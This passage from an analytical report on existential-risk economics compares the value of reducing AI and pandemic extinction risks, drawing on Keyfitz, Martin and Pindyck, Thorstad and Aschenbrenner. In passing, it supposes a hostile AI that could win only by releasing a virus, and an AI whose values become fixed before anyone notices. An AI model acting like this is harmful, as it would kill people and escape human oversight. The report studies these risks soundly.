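People also misjudge these choices when they know all the numbers. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) gave participants an imaginary $100 million to divide among three independent dangers. In the first experiment, 783 people learned how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that likelihood. The best division gives more money to a danger if each dollar raises the chance of surviving it by a larger proportion. Participants spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive.

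In the paper's example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, although it adds only five percentage points instead of 40, because it multiplies humanity's chance of surviving both catastrophes by 2.25 instead of 2.

Few forecasters expect dangers that large. In a forum discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the mistake matters little when humanity has at least a 90% chance of surviving each risk. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, raising the first slightly is worth only 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. A donor who accepts Irving's even odds for AI falls outside that range and should worry about making the participants' mistake.

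### When each danger comes

The model so far leaves out when each risk occurs, which can matter more than the 50% chance that AI kills everyone. Suppose the 3% pandemic risk is spread evenly over a century, and that in year 10 AI either kills everyone, with a probability of 50%, or turns out well and is never a danger again.

If pandemics remain as dangerous as before, removing the risk from them gains 1.5% of V, half of what it would gain in a world without AI. But a good outcome from AI might end the pandemic risk too, for example because AI systems design a cure for any new virus within days. Then only the pandemic risk in the first ten years matters, which is 0.3 percentage points. There is still a 50% chance that AI kills the people saved, so the gain falls to 0.15% of V, a tenth of what it would be if pandemics remained as dangerous as before.

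For a donor who thinks both outcomes are equally likely, the expected gain is about 0.8% of V, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which pandemics remain dangerous.

The kind of pandemic work also matters, because some kinds take effect sooner. Better ventilation in public buildings might take 15 years to install, which would be too late to prevent any extinctions if AI ends pandemics in year 10. A stockpile of masks could be ready next year. Bostrom's warning about biological weapons suggests the pandemic risk might also be higher in the early years. If two of the three percentage points of risk came in the first decade, removing the pandemic risk would gain at least 1% of V even if AI later ended pandemics.

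How people avoid extinction by AI therefore matters too. If they make AI safe and it ends pandemics, humanity has a 99.7% chance of surviving the century. If they never build AI, the pandemic risk lasts the full hundred years and the chance is 97%. This difference of 2.7 percentage points is small compared with a 50% risk from AI, but it would matter more than the AI risk to anyone who put that risk below about 2.7%.

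### Competing causes of death

Demographers have long dealt with the same problem in individual lives. In the 1970s, cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths in the United States, about 350,000 a year. The people saved by a cure would later have died of something else. In *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, Keyfitz (1977) calculated that, at the death rates of 1964, eliminating cancer would have added only 2.265 years to the life expectancy of American men, or 3%.

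Keyfitz calls this the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. Taken to its extreme, it implies that curing cancer only means people die of heart disease instead. Keyfitz thinks this goes too far, because it matters how much longer they live. Cancer struck only about ten years earlier than heart disease, so a cure would have added little. Tuberculosis and childbirth had killed people much younger, so preventing those deaths gave many people decades more life.

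The time between dangers matters for extinction in the same way, at least to someone who counts only the people alive now. Suppose those people have an average of 40 years left, and a pandemic would otherwise kill them all in year 5. Without AI, preventing the pandemic would give them an average of 35 more years. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone in year 10, the expected gain falls to 20 years, which is the five years before the AI danger plus half of the 30 years after it. If the AI danger comes in year 30 instead, the expected gain is 30 years. The delay matters little to someone who cares mainly about later generations, because nearly all of V comes after both dates.

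Curing two diseases also raises life expectancy by more than the sum of the gains from curing each one alone. Suppose three diseases each kill 1% of people a year at every age, and there is no other cause of death. Life expectancy is about 33 years. Curing one disease raises it to 50, a gain of 17 years, but curing two raises it to 100, a gain of 67. That is twice the sum of the separate gains, because people live longer after the first cure and so benefit more from the second. The effects of small improvements nearly add up, and Keyfitz proposed a measure based on such improvements, partly to help decide which diseases researchers should work on.

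Unlike a patient saved from cancer, who will still die within decades, a humanity that survives both AI and pandemics might face no comparable danger for a very long time. If new dangers of the same size arrived every century, humanity's position would be much closer to the patient's, and V would be far smaller.

### Dangers with common causes

Keyfitz treats his estimate of the gain from curing cancer as an upper limit, because people who get cancer are probably less healthy in other ways than others their age. Extinction risks may be linked in a similar way, since a world whose governments fail to regulate dangerous virus research may also fail to regulate AI. The 50% AI risk is an average, and it could be 70% in the worlds that a pandemic would otherwise destroy. In that case, removing a 10% pandemic risk would gain 3% of V instead of 5%.

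The limits on what each kind of work can gain depend on how much the two dangers overlap, meaning how often both would be fatal in the same world. The table varies only this overlap, keeping p at 50% and q at 10%.

| When the pandemic would be fatal | Total risk | Gain from removing the pandemic risk | Gain from removing the AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where AI would be fatal too | 50% | nothing | 40% of V |
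| Independently of AI | 55% | 5% of V | 45% of V |
| Only where AI would not be fatal | 60% | 10% of V | 50% of V |

Between the first row and the last, the value of pandemic work rises from zero to the full 10%, while the value of AI work changes by only a quarter. The value of reducing the smaller risk therefore depends much more on how the two risks overlap. Because the risks share causes such as bad government, the true values are more likely to lie between the first two rows than between the last two.

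One danger can also cause the other. Suppose that four of the ten percentage points of pandemic risk come from viruses that terrorists design with AI's help. Making AI safe against misuse as well as takeover would then cut pandemic risk to 6% and raise humanity's chance of survival from 45% to 94%, a gain of 49% of V instead of 45%.

Pandemic defences also gain value from such links. Suppose two of the 50 percentage points of extinction risk from AI come from a hostile AI that could win only by releasing a virus. Defences that stop every virus would then add 7% of V instead of 5%. Removing those two points adds a full 2% of V because the chance of extinction by AI halves the gain from reducing other pandemic risk, but not the gain from reducing AI risk itself.

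A problem that could never kill everyone by itself can also matter by raising the AI risk. *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which might raise tensions between countries and so set off a race to build AI. If climate change added one percentage point to the AI risk, preventing it would be worth 0.9% of V, even if warming could not cause extinction directly. A nuclear war over who controls AI could be classed as either nuclear risk or AI risk, so a donor who takes one estimate from a nuclear expert and another from an AI expert may count it twice.

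*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises treating these dangers as nearly independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which one is the biggest. The criticism matters most if links between the dangers account for much of the risk, as they would if most of the fatal pandemics began with AI-designed viruses. The remedy is to estimate the links and include them in the calculation, which works just as well with them. But donors lack good evidence for the numbers. The four points and two points above are only illustrations, and separate forecasts for AI and for pandemics, however careful, don't show how often both would happen in the same world.

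### Catastrophes that people survive

When catastrophes make people poorer without killing them, the interaction reverses. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, model disasters that destroy part of consumption (the goods and services people use). They measure the value of averting a disaster by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up, starting now, to avoid it.

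In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to arrive at a future date, and each would halve consumption. If only one were coming, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. If both are coming, averting one is worth 40% and averting both is worth 60%, which is less than the 80% total from valuing each separately. In the extinction model, by contrast, a second danger lowers the value of averting the first, and averting both is worth more than the sum of the values of averting each while the other remains.

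Averting one catastrophe is worth more when the other will make everyone poor, because a further loss harms people more when they are already poor. The example sets η, the measure of how quickly extra money loses its value, at 2. Falling from full consumption to half then reduces welfare by one unit, and falling from half to a quarter reduces it by two. This effect disappears if the other catastrophe is extinction, because nobody is left to be poor, and averting the first catastrophe is then wasted.

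The result holds only if η is above 1. When η is 1, the value GiveWell uses for income, the other catastrophe makes no difference, so society can compare the cost and benefit of averting each one separately.

Above 1, the costs interact as well. Suppose averting either catastrophe in the example costs 35% of consumption. Society would pay 40% to avert either one alone, but it should avert only one. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% would hurt them more than averting the second catastrophe would help. In another example there are three catastrophes. Averting the worst is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting either of the others is worth three eighths and costs a fifth. Society should avert the worst if it can avert only one, but if it can avert more, its best policy is to avert the two smaller ones and let the worst happen.

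These results are for governments considering projects on the scale of the whole economy. A donor who spends $10 million doesn't make the world noticeably poorer, so they can ignore the interaction between costs. But a second danger still changes the benefits of what donors fund. Donors who expect AI to cause mass unemployment that people survive have a reason to value protection against further economic losses more, while those who expect AI to kill everyone have a reason to value it less.

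Adding deaths to the model doesn't by itself make it a better model of extinction. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019) considers pandemics that kill a small share of the population, alongside economic collapses. In its model, society would give up more than 10% of consumption to end the threat of pandemics, and each threat still raises the value of removing the other. But this result depends partly on how the model treats the dead. With η at 2, it equates a death with a fall to an eighth of the person's former consumption, and a later recession shrinks that eighth too, as if it could still harm the dead. Martin and Pindyck interpret the remaining consumption as wealth that passes to heirs, which is reasonable when a pandemic kills 4% of people but not when extinction leaves no heirs.

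The paper also describes a "dead anyway" effect, which does carry over to extinction. People who will probably die soon have little use for savings, so they will pay more than others for the same reduction in their risk of death. A foundation that would otherwise save its $10 million until after year 10 is in a similar position. The 50% risk from AI halves the value of both its savings and pandemic prevention, so the foundation should pay as much for prevention as it would in a world without AI.

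## The value of lasting gains when extinction risk never falls

V, the value of humanity's future, could be billions of years of life if humanity will be safe once it gets past AI and engineered viruses, but it is only a few centuries of life if the danger returns every century.

Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) proposed a simple way to work out how few, and found the value of reducing the risk "large, but not overwhelming". Sittler developed the idea in a manuscript, *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), which the philosopher Thorstad cites under the name Adamczewski. Thorstad then built an argument on it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and later in *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

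Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing has any value. A century counts only if people reach the end of it, so this one is worth v(1 − r) in expectation, the next v(1 − r)², and so on. The whole future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, that is 4v, or the value of four centuries like ours. At 1%, it is 99v. By Sittler's formula, half of this value falls within the first 69 centuries at a 1% risk, and within just over three centuries at 20%.

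Thorstad uses 20% to represent pessimism, which is close to the median estimate of 19% for extinction risk by 2100 at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. Some AI researchers are more pessimistic. Hubinger's minimum of 10% covered only the next decade, but if every later decade were as dangerous, r would be 65% and the whole future would be worth about half as much as one century.

### The gain from one safer century

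Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, an increase of fr. People who survive will have had this century, worth v, and will then face the same prospects as we do now, worth v(1 − r)/r. Survival is therefore worth

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

Multiplying the extra chance of survival by the value of survival gives fr × v/r = fv. The risk cancels out.

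Removing all of this century's risk therefore adds exactly v to the value of the future. At r = 20%, the value rises from 4v to 5v, and at r = 1%, from 99v to 100v. The gain is the same because the project is 20 times as likely to save humanity in the more dangerous world, but the future it saves there has only a twentieth of the expected value.

Ord, whom Sittler quotes, says there is "no sweet spot" between a high risk, which leaves little future to protect, and a low one, which nobody can reduce by much. Halving the risk would gain half a century. Ord thinks this gain is roughly proportionate to the difficulty, since halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much heavier surveillance.

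### Thorstad's variations

Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so perhaps we should compare equal cuts in percentage points. This comparison is less favourable to the pessimist, because each point removed is worth 0.01 × v/r. That is 0.05v when r = 20% and v when r = 1%, where one point is the entire risk.

Later centuries may also be better than this one, because they have more people or happier ones. Thorstad considers value that grows linearly (the second century is worth 2v and the third 3v), quadratically (4v and 9v) or cubically (8v and 27v). Cubic growth might describe a civilisation settling space in every direction at a fixed speed. The gain is still fr times the value survivors can expect. With linear growth that value is v/r², so the gain is fv/r.

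Finally, a project might cut the risk by the same fraction f in every century. The value of the future would then rise from v/r − v to v/((1 − f)r) − v, a gain of (v/r) × f/(1 − f). For example, permanently halving a 20% risk per century would raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v.

The table shows the gain from cutting the risk by a tenth, except in the second row.

| What changes | Gain | r = 20% | r = 1% |
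|---|---|---|---|
| This century's risk falls by a tenth | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| This century's risk falls by one percentage point | 0.01v/r | 0.05v | 1v |
| A tenth, with linear growth | fv/r | 0.5v | 10v |
| A tenth, with quadratic growth | f(2 − r)v/r² | 4.5v | 1,990v |
| A tenth, with cubic growth | f(r² − 6r + 6)v/r³ | 60.5v | about 594,000v |
| A tenth in every century | (v/r) × f/(1 − f) | 0.56v | 11v |

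A cut in risk could also last a few centuries and then end. Eliminating the risk completely for the next N centuries gains exactly Nv, so an institution that kept humanity perfectly safe for 500 years would add five centuries' worth of value. Real institutions probably weaken gradually. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to effects that last for different lengths of time. If a small cut lost half its strength every century, it would be worth about 1.7 times as much as a cut in this century alone at r = 20%, and about twice as much at r = 1%.

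If value grows by more than 25% a century, it outpaces a 20% risk of extinction per century, and the model's total expected value is infinite. That growth rate is only 0.22% a year, and world population has grown much faster over the last century. But no economy can grow exponentially for ever. Thorstad calculates that income per person, growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

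Many philosophers believe both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes his conclusion as a reversal of the usual strategy of stressing how high the risk is to win support for reducing it. In his models, a higher risk per century (r) never raises the gain from reducing risk and usually lowers it. The reduction is larger when the value of later centuries grows faster. Raising r from 1% to 20% divides the gain by 20 with linear growth, by about 440 with quadratic growth and by nearly 10,000 with cubic growth.

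Thorstad's algebra is right, but he uses r for both this century's risk and the risk in every later century. If we call this century's risk r₁ and keep r for the later ones, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × r₁ × v/r. Evidence that the next few decades are dangerous therefore raises the value of prevention, while evidence of danger in later centuries lowers it. These effects cancel in Thorstad's model only because it raises both risks together. Most of the AI forecasts earlier in this report concern the next decade or century and give no information about risk in the year 2500.

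### Improvements that last for ever

The same sum gives the value of other long-term work. A project that makes every century better by g for as long as humanity lasts is worth g(1 − r)/r, which is 4g at r = 20% and 99g at r = 1%.

Eradicating a disease that would otherwise kill 500,000 people a year forever would save 50 million lives a century. The expected total is nearly 5 billion lives if extinction risk stays at 1% a century, and 200 million if it stays at 20%. The second figure is still enormous, but only about 4% of the first.

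Persistent risk therefore lowers the value of a lasting improvement but not the value of a proportional cut in this century's risk. Suppose one project would make every century 0.1% better, and another would cut this century's risk by 1%. At r = 1%, the improvement is worth 0.099v, about ten times the 0.01v from the safety project. At r = 20%, the improvement is worth only 0.004v, while the safety project is still worth 0.01v. The two are equal when r is about 9%.

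Someone who accepts Thorstad's model and expects extinction risk to stay high permanently has no reason to move money from preventing extinction to improving the distant future, but may have a reason to move it to helping people alive today. *High risk, low reward* suggests this because money saved for later generations also loses value when those generations may never exist. If the risk is 20% a century, a benefit that arrives ten centuries from now keeps only 11% of its expected value. Thorstad points out that this could keep the far future from dominating our decisions even if we don't value benefits less just because they come later.

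Few improvements last forever. A reform might be worth g in its first century and half as much in each century after that, because laws change or somebody else would have made the same reform later. Its total value would then be 1.3g at r = 20% and just under 2g at r = 1%. The higher persistent risk reduces the reform's value by only about a third, because most of the benefit that extinction would cancel was going to fade anyway. Similarly, the risk in the year 3000 hardly affects the value of a tuberculosis vaccine that another team would have invented within fifty years.

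Uncertainty about r raises the expected value of lasting improvements. A donor who thinks 20% and 1% equally likely should value a permanent improvement at the average of 4g and 99g, or 51.5g. Using the average risk of 10.5% instead would give only 8.5g, and Weitzman found the same mistake with interest rates. If the donor also allows a 1% chance that the risk is one in a million per century, that possibility alone adds about 10,000g. A donor therefore needs to be very sure that risk is permanently high before dismissing lasting improvements. This uncertainty doesn't affect the value of the proportional cut, which is fv at every r.

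### Cumulative risk and background risk

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) that well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. The working version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), gives the calculations. Two of the three mistakes concern persistent risk.

One mistake is to confuse the risk over all of future history with the risk in a single century. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8). A reduction that small sounds like something any serious programme could achieve.

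But the calculation uses cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point during the billion years. Lowering cumulative risk by that amount would leave humanity with at least a 10^-8 chance of surviving all ten million centuries. A chance that high requires a risk per century below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's figure of 1.6 is slightly too low). That is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that pessimists expect this century.

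If the risk stays at 20% a century, the chance of lasting the full billion years has nearly a million zeros after the decimal point. Removing all of this century's risk would only multiply that chance by 1.25, so the value of reducing it comes almost entirely from the next few centuries. With a billion people alive, one century is worth a billion lives, so saving an expected 100 million lives requires cutting this century's risk by a tenth (f = 10%), from 20% to 18%. That cut of two percentage points is two million times the one Bostrom described.

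Thorstad admits that Bostrom's claim would be correct if humanity faced a single danger and was then safe for a billion years, because this century's risk would then equal the cumulative risk. Sittler, following Ord, criticises a "trivial model" with the same weakness. It sets the value of the future at (1 − R)A, where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk of failing to get there. A donor who uses this century's risk as R assumes that no later century is dangerous.

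Lowering cumulative risk also depends on future generations. If humanity wants to keep the risk to one in a million per century, and this generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. We could not monitor them or punish them for taking chances, and each would be tempted to leave the sacrifice to the next.

The other mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger that a project does not reduce. In the last section, a 50% risk from AI only halved the value of pandemic work, because people who survived that risk were safe from AI afterwards. A background danger that returns every century lowers the value of such work much more.

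Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion on biosecurity to lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that if humanity avoided extinction, it would have a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10^16 years of life. One of their three methods put the biological risk at between 0.005% and 0.014% a century, which made the cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so the programme looked highly cost-effective.

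Let b be the biological risk and r the total risk, including b. If the programme lowers b by 1% this century, the chance of survival rises by 0.01b and the gain is 0.01b × v/r, which is 0.01v times the biological share of the total risk. If the programme lowers b by 1% in every century, the gain is roughly 0.01b × v/r². The table gives Thorstad's revised costs.

| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's third method | Total risk 1% a century | Total risk 20% a century |
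|---|---|---|
| 1% less biological risk in every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 1% less biological risk in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with a benchmark of about $100 per year of life, based on GiveWell's estimates for the best global health charities. Only the top left figure is lower. At a total risk of 20%, the programme goes from better than the best charities to hundreds of times worse, although its cost and its effect on biological risk this century do not change.

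This matters most for work on small risks. The biological risk in the table is at most 0.07% of a 20% total, so nearly all the risk comes from things the programme can't affect. Work on a larger risk loses much less value. In Ord's estimates, AI accounts for 60% of the total existential risk this century and pandemics for 20%. If those shares applied to extinction too, cutting the AI risk by 1% would gain 0.006v and cutting the pandemic risk by 1% would gain 0.002v. Someone who thinks AI is the main danger can therefore accept Thorstad's point about background risk and still have little reason to give up on AI safety.

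### Whether acknowledging the risk discourages prevention

Growiec and Prettner also think that a high extinction risk weakens the case for prevention, but their reason is that it makes people impatient. They warn of a spiral in which neglecting prevention raises the risk, and the higher risk makes people even more impatient. To break it, they suggest arrangements that commit people in advance, such as binding carbon prices, weapons treaties and international coordination on AI safety.

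Growiec and Prettner's model measures patience, though, which is different from the value of preventing extinction. Suppose people's estimate of the extinction risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, and they expect it to stay there. A steady benefit that lasts as long as humanity does then falls in value from 999 years' worth to 99. The model describes this effect, which would make people less willing to pay for a university or a cathedral. But removing all of next year's risk would add an average of one year to humanity's future at either estimate. If we add this one-year cut in risk to their equations, with constant population and consumption, the extinction risk cancels out, as it does in Thorstad's simple model.

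Their conclusion does follow for some kinds of prevention. An institution that would cut the risk in every century by a tenth is worth 11v at a permanent risk of 1% and 0.56v at 20%, so pessimists have less reason to build it. The same is true of a project that removes a fixed number of percentage points. Higher risk also lowers the value of slow projects, though by less. Research that would cut the risk by a tenth only in the third century from now is worth 0.098v at 1% and 0.064v at 20%, because humanity has to survive two centuries before anyone can use it.

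Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in both cases, so the conclusion does not follow for proportional cuts. If people learn that only the present century is dangerous, the opposite conclusion follows. When this century's risk rises from 1% to 20% and later centuries stay at 1%, the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth rises from 0.1v to 2v. Many people who worry about AI believe that the danger is concentrated in this century, so learning that it is greater than they thought should make them want to spend more on preventing it.

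People who hear that extinction is likely may not respond as they should. They might lose all interest in the future, including the part they could save. Growiec and Prettner suggest convincing the public that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities, would lower the risk. That seems like good advice whatever the truth about impatience.

### When one century is still worth saving

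A gain of at most one century is small compared with a billion years, but a full century with ten billion people alive contains 10^12 years of life. At Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per year of life, doing as much good through ordinary charity would cost $100 trillion.

Cutting this century's extinction risk by a relative 1% would gain 10 billion years of life, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. This would beat the best global health charities if it cost less than $1 trillion. A donor with $1 million could buy about 10,000 years of life through charity. To match that by preventing extinction, the donor would have to reduce this century's risk by one part in a hundred million, for example from 20% to 19.9999998%.

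Thorstad's example of a poor investment is an action that cuts the risk by one part in a trillion. On these figures it would save one year of life, so helping several people out of poverty could easily do more good. The example is fair, but it doesn't show that prevention is generally a bad use of money. If the $250 billion that Millett and Snyder-Beattie imagined could cut all extinction risk by 1%, it would save a year of life for $25. If it could cut only the AI risk by 1%, and AI were 60% of the total, the cost would be about $42. Both are better than $100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme did badly in Thorstad's table because it addressed less than a thousandth of the danger. But nobody has shown that $250 billion would cut the risk from AI by 1%, and it might cut it by half as much or not at all.

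The comparison can work even without counting future generations. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that 7.6 billion people had an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction tomorrow would cost them 247 billion years of life. Lowering a 20% risk to 19.8% would save at most 490 million of those years. At the same benchmark, that would be worth up to $49 billion, though the true limit is lower because extinction might come late in the century, when many of these people would have died anyway.

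Thorstad accepts much of this. He allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to living people alone, and he sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. He disputes the claim that prevention is astronomically better than everything else. A donor deciding where to give next year needs only a project that is better than the alternatives, even if it is not astronomically better.

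The number of people who live in later centuries could still change the result in either direction. Thorstad cites demographers who expect birth rates to stay low, leaving only 20 to 30 billion people yet to be born even without a catastrophe. If 25 billion people each lived 75 years, cutting a 20% risk by 1% would save at most 3.8 billion years of future people's lives. The break-even cost would then be about $375 billion instead of $1 trillion.

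The pessimist could hope for a sudden expansion instead. Thorstad discusses an estimate that the solar system could support 10^19 lives a century. Suppose humanity reaches that number ten centuries from now and the risk stays at 20% a century. The chance of surviving that long is only 11%, yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, would add about 10^17 expected lives. That is ten million times as many as an Earth of ten billion people holds in a century. Persistent risk alone therefore does not rule out astronomical value. Thorstad's argument also requires that later centuries not be too much larger than ours, and he has better evidence for that over the next few hundred years than over the next few thousand.

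## Whether the period of high risk ends soon

Preventing extinction looks only modestly valuable in Thorstad's simple model because the danger returns every century. Many people who worry about extinction think instead that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short period of high extinction risk followed by a very long period of very low risk.

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that civilisations on many worlds quickly discover how to destroy themselves. Some place limits on what they do with that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the others die. Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord calls this period the Precipice, dates it from the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and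 doubts that it can last more than a few centuries.

Ord expects the period of high risk to be short because humanity is unlikely to survive such a high risk for long. At one in six per century, humanity has a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries, so the danger will probably be over within a thousand years. But it could end in extinction, so to show that prevention is extremely valuable, a pessimist also needs a reason to expect safety afterwards.

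### How much a safe future adds

Suppose the extinction risk is r in each of the next N centuries, starting with this one, and a much lower s in every century after that. If humanity reaches the safe period, that period is worth v(1 − s)/s, by the same sum as before. If s is 0.01%, this is 9,999v.

A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Survivors have this century and whatever they live to see of the other dangerous ones. They also have a (1 − r)^(N−1) chance of reaching the safe period. Multiplying the extra chance of survival by the value of all this gives a gain of

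fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign is the gain from the dangerous centuries, and it never exceeds fv, the whole gain when the risk is permanent. The rest comes from the safe period. If the danger ends with this century (N = 1), the formula simplifies to fv × r/s.

The table gives the gain in multiples of fv when r is 20%.

| Risk per century afterwards | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
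|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 270 | 30 | 1 |

Thorstad gives a similar table in *High risk, low reward*. His figures are a tenth of these, apart from rounding, because he sets f at 10%. His table starts at N = 2, so it leaves out the case many AI researchers have in mind, in which the danger lasts only one century. This makes little difference, because cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 200v if the danger lasts one century and 160v if it lasts two.

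How long the danger lasts matters much more over a millennium or two. Each extra century at 20% risk cuts the value of the safe period by about a fifth, so ten extra centuries cut it by nearly 90%, as much as a tenfold rise in the later risk would. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day this year. The first should try hard to survive until Monday, while the second is almost certain to die whatever they do today and might as well enjoy the time left.

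*Summary*, Harris's short account of Thorstad's paper, describes the hypothesis as a period of danger lasting less than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1% a century. A pessimist needs stricter limits than these. If the risk were 20% a century for 40 centuries, prevention would be worth hardly more than fv, even if the later risk were only 0.01% a century. For prevention to be worth 100fv at that later risk, the danger has to end within about 14 centuries.

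The formula also shows when a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. If ten centuries are dangerous, the gain from prevention rises until r is about 10%, then falls because humanity becomes too unlikely to survive the other nine. In general, for N dangerous centuries, the gain is largest when r is close to 1/N. With two dangerous centuries, a higher risk therefore strengthens the case for prevention until the risk reaches about 50% in each.

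### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because it had become powerful without becoming wise, so one hope is that it will become wise enough to handle its power. Ord treats humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Bostrom writes more cautiously that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century.

Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how this would lower the risk far enough. Going from 20% a century to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold fall. A country with 5% of the world's people has a direct interest in only 5% of the lives that extinction would end. A world government would have an interest in all of them, so Thorstad concludes that unity could make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to those in power. The effect of patience is also limited, since voters would probably reject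 a government much more patient than they are.

The twentyfold limit is less convincing than it looks, because it measures how much governments care about the risk, not how large the risk is. Some dangers exist only because of rivalry. If two states are racing to build AI because each fears the other, uniting them would end the race, even if the new government cared no more about extinction than the old ones did. Uniting states would do less to stop a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus.

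Thorstad's complaint about missing details is harder to answer. People have made some dangerous activities, such as flying, much safer, but engineers learned a lot of what they know from crashes. An extinction would leave no one to learn from it, though people can still learn from near misses and smaller disasters.

### Richer societies buying safety

Thorstad considers an economic argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis. It comes from a growth model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In the model, as people get richer, extra spending improves their lives less, while they have more to lose by dying. So they become willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety.

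Suppose each doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, and life is only just worth living on $100 a year. A year of life on $1,600 is then worth four doublings, and a year on $25,600 is worth eight. Giving up 1% of income lowers welfare by the same amount in both societies, but each year lost to extinction is worth twice as much in the richer one. The richer society should therefore give up about twice as large a share of its income to remove the same small risk.

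In the model, society divides its workers and researchers between consumption goods and safety goods. The extinction risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety goods, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If society divides its effort in the best way, the risk can rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar one for pollution. Aschenbrenner thinks humanity may be near the top of the curve, advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety.

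Much depends on ε and β. If both are 1, the risk depends only on the ratio of C to H. A society that puts 1% of its effort into safety would have to raise that to about 95% to cut the risk 2,000-fold. If β is 2, the risk falls as the economy grows, even if safety's share stays at 1%. An economy growing at 2% a year would be 2,000 times as large in about 380 years, and the risk would be 2,000 times lower. If the risk started at 20% a century, humanity would have an 89% chance of never dying out. Aschenbrenner accepts that if growth adds a lot of risk and the returns to research fall quickly, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

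Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an earlier version of Clancy's report, cites health's growing share of spending and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. Health spending is weak evidence about extinction, though, because it mostly protects the people it is spent on. Spending to prevent extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave it to others.

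Thorstad, too, objects that Aschenbrenner's result describes what an ideal planner would do, while pessimists usually believe that governments badly neglect extinction risk. He also argues that the danger from AI and engineered viruses comes from new technology rather than from consumption, and that research meant for safety can add to it. For instance, a technology for deflecting asteroids could protect Earth, but Ord fears that someone could use it to send one towards Earth.

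In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also doubt that the risk would fall by itself. They point out that a failure to coordinate could prevent the fall, as could the arrival of an AI whose values became fixed before anyone noticed that growth was raising the risk.

In later work, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell answer part of this criticism by treating technology itself as the source of danger. They separate the risk of staying in a dangerous condition from the risk of moving to a new one, a distinction that *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom. A state risk, such as living with nuclear weapons, grows the longer the condition lasts. A step risk, such as switching on the first superintelligence, comes from the change itself, however long people wait beforehand.

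If the risk is all state risk, faster progress can make humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) explains that faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology and makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. If a dangerous stage lasts 100 years and carries a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 90%.

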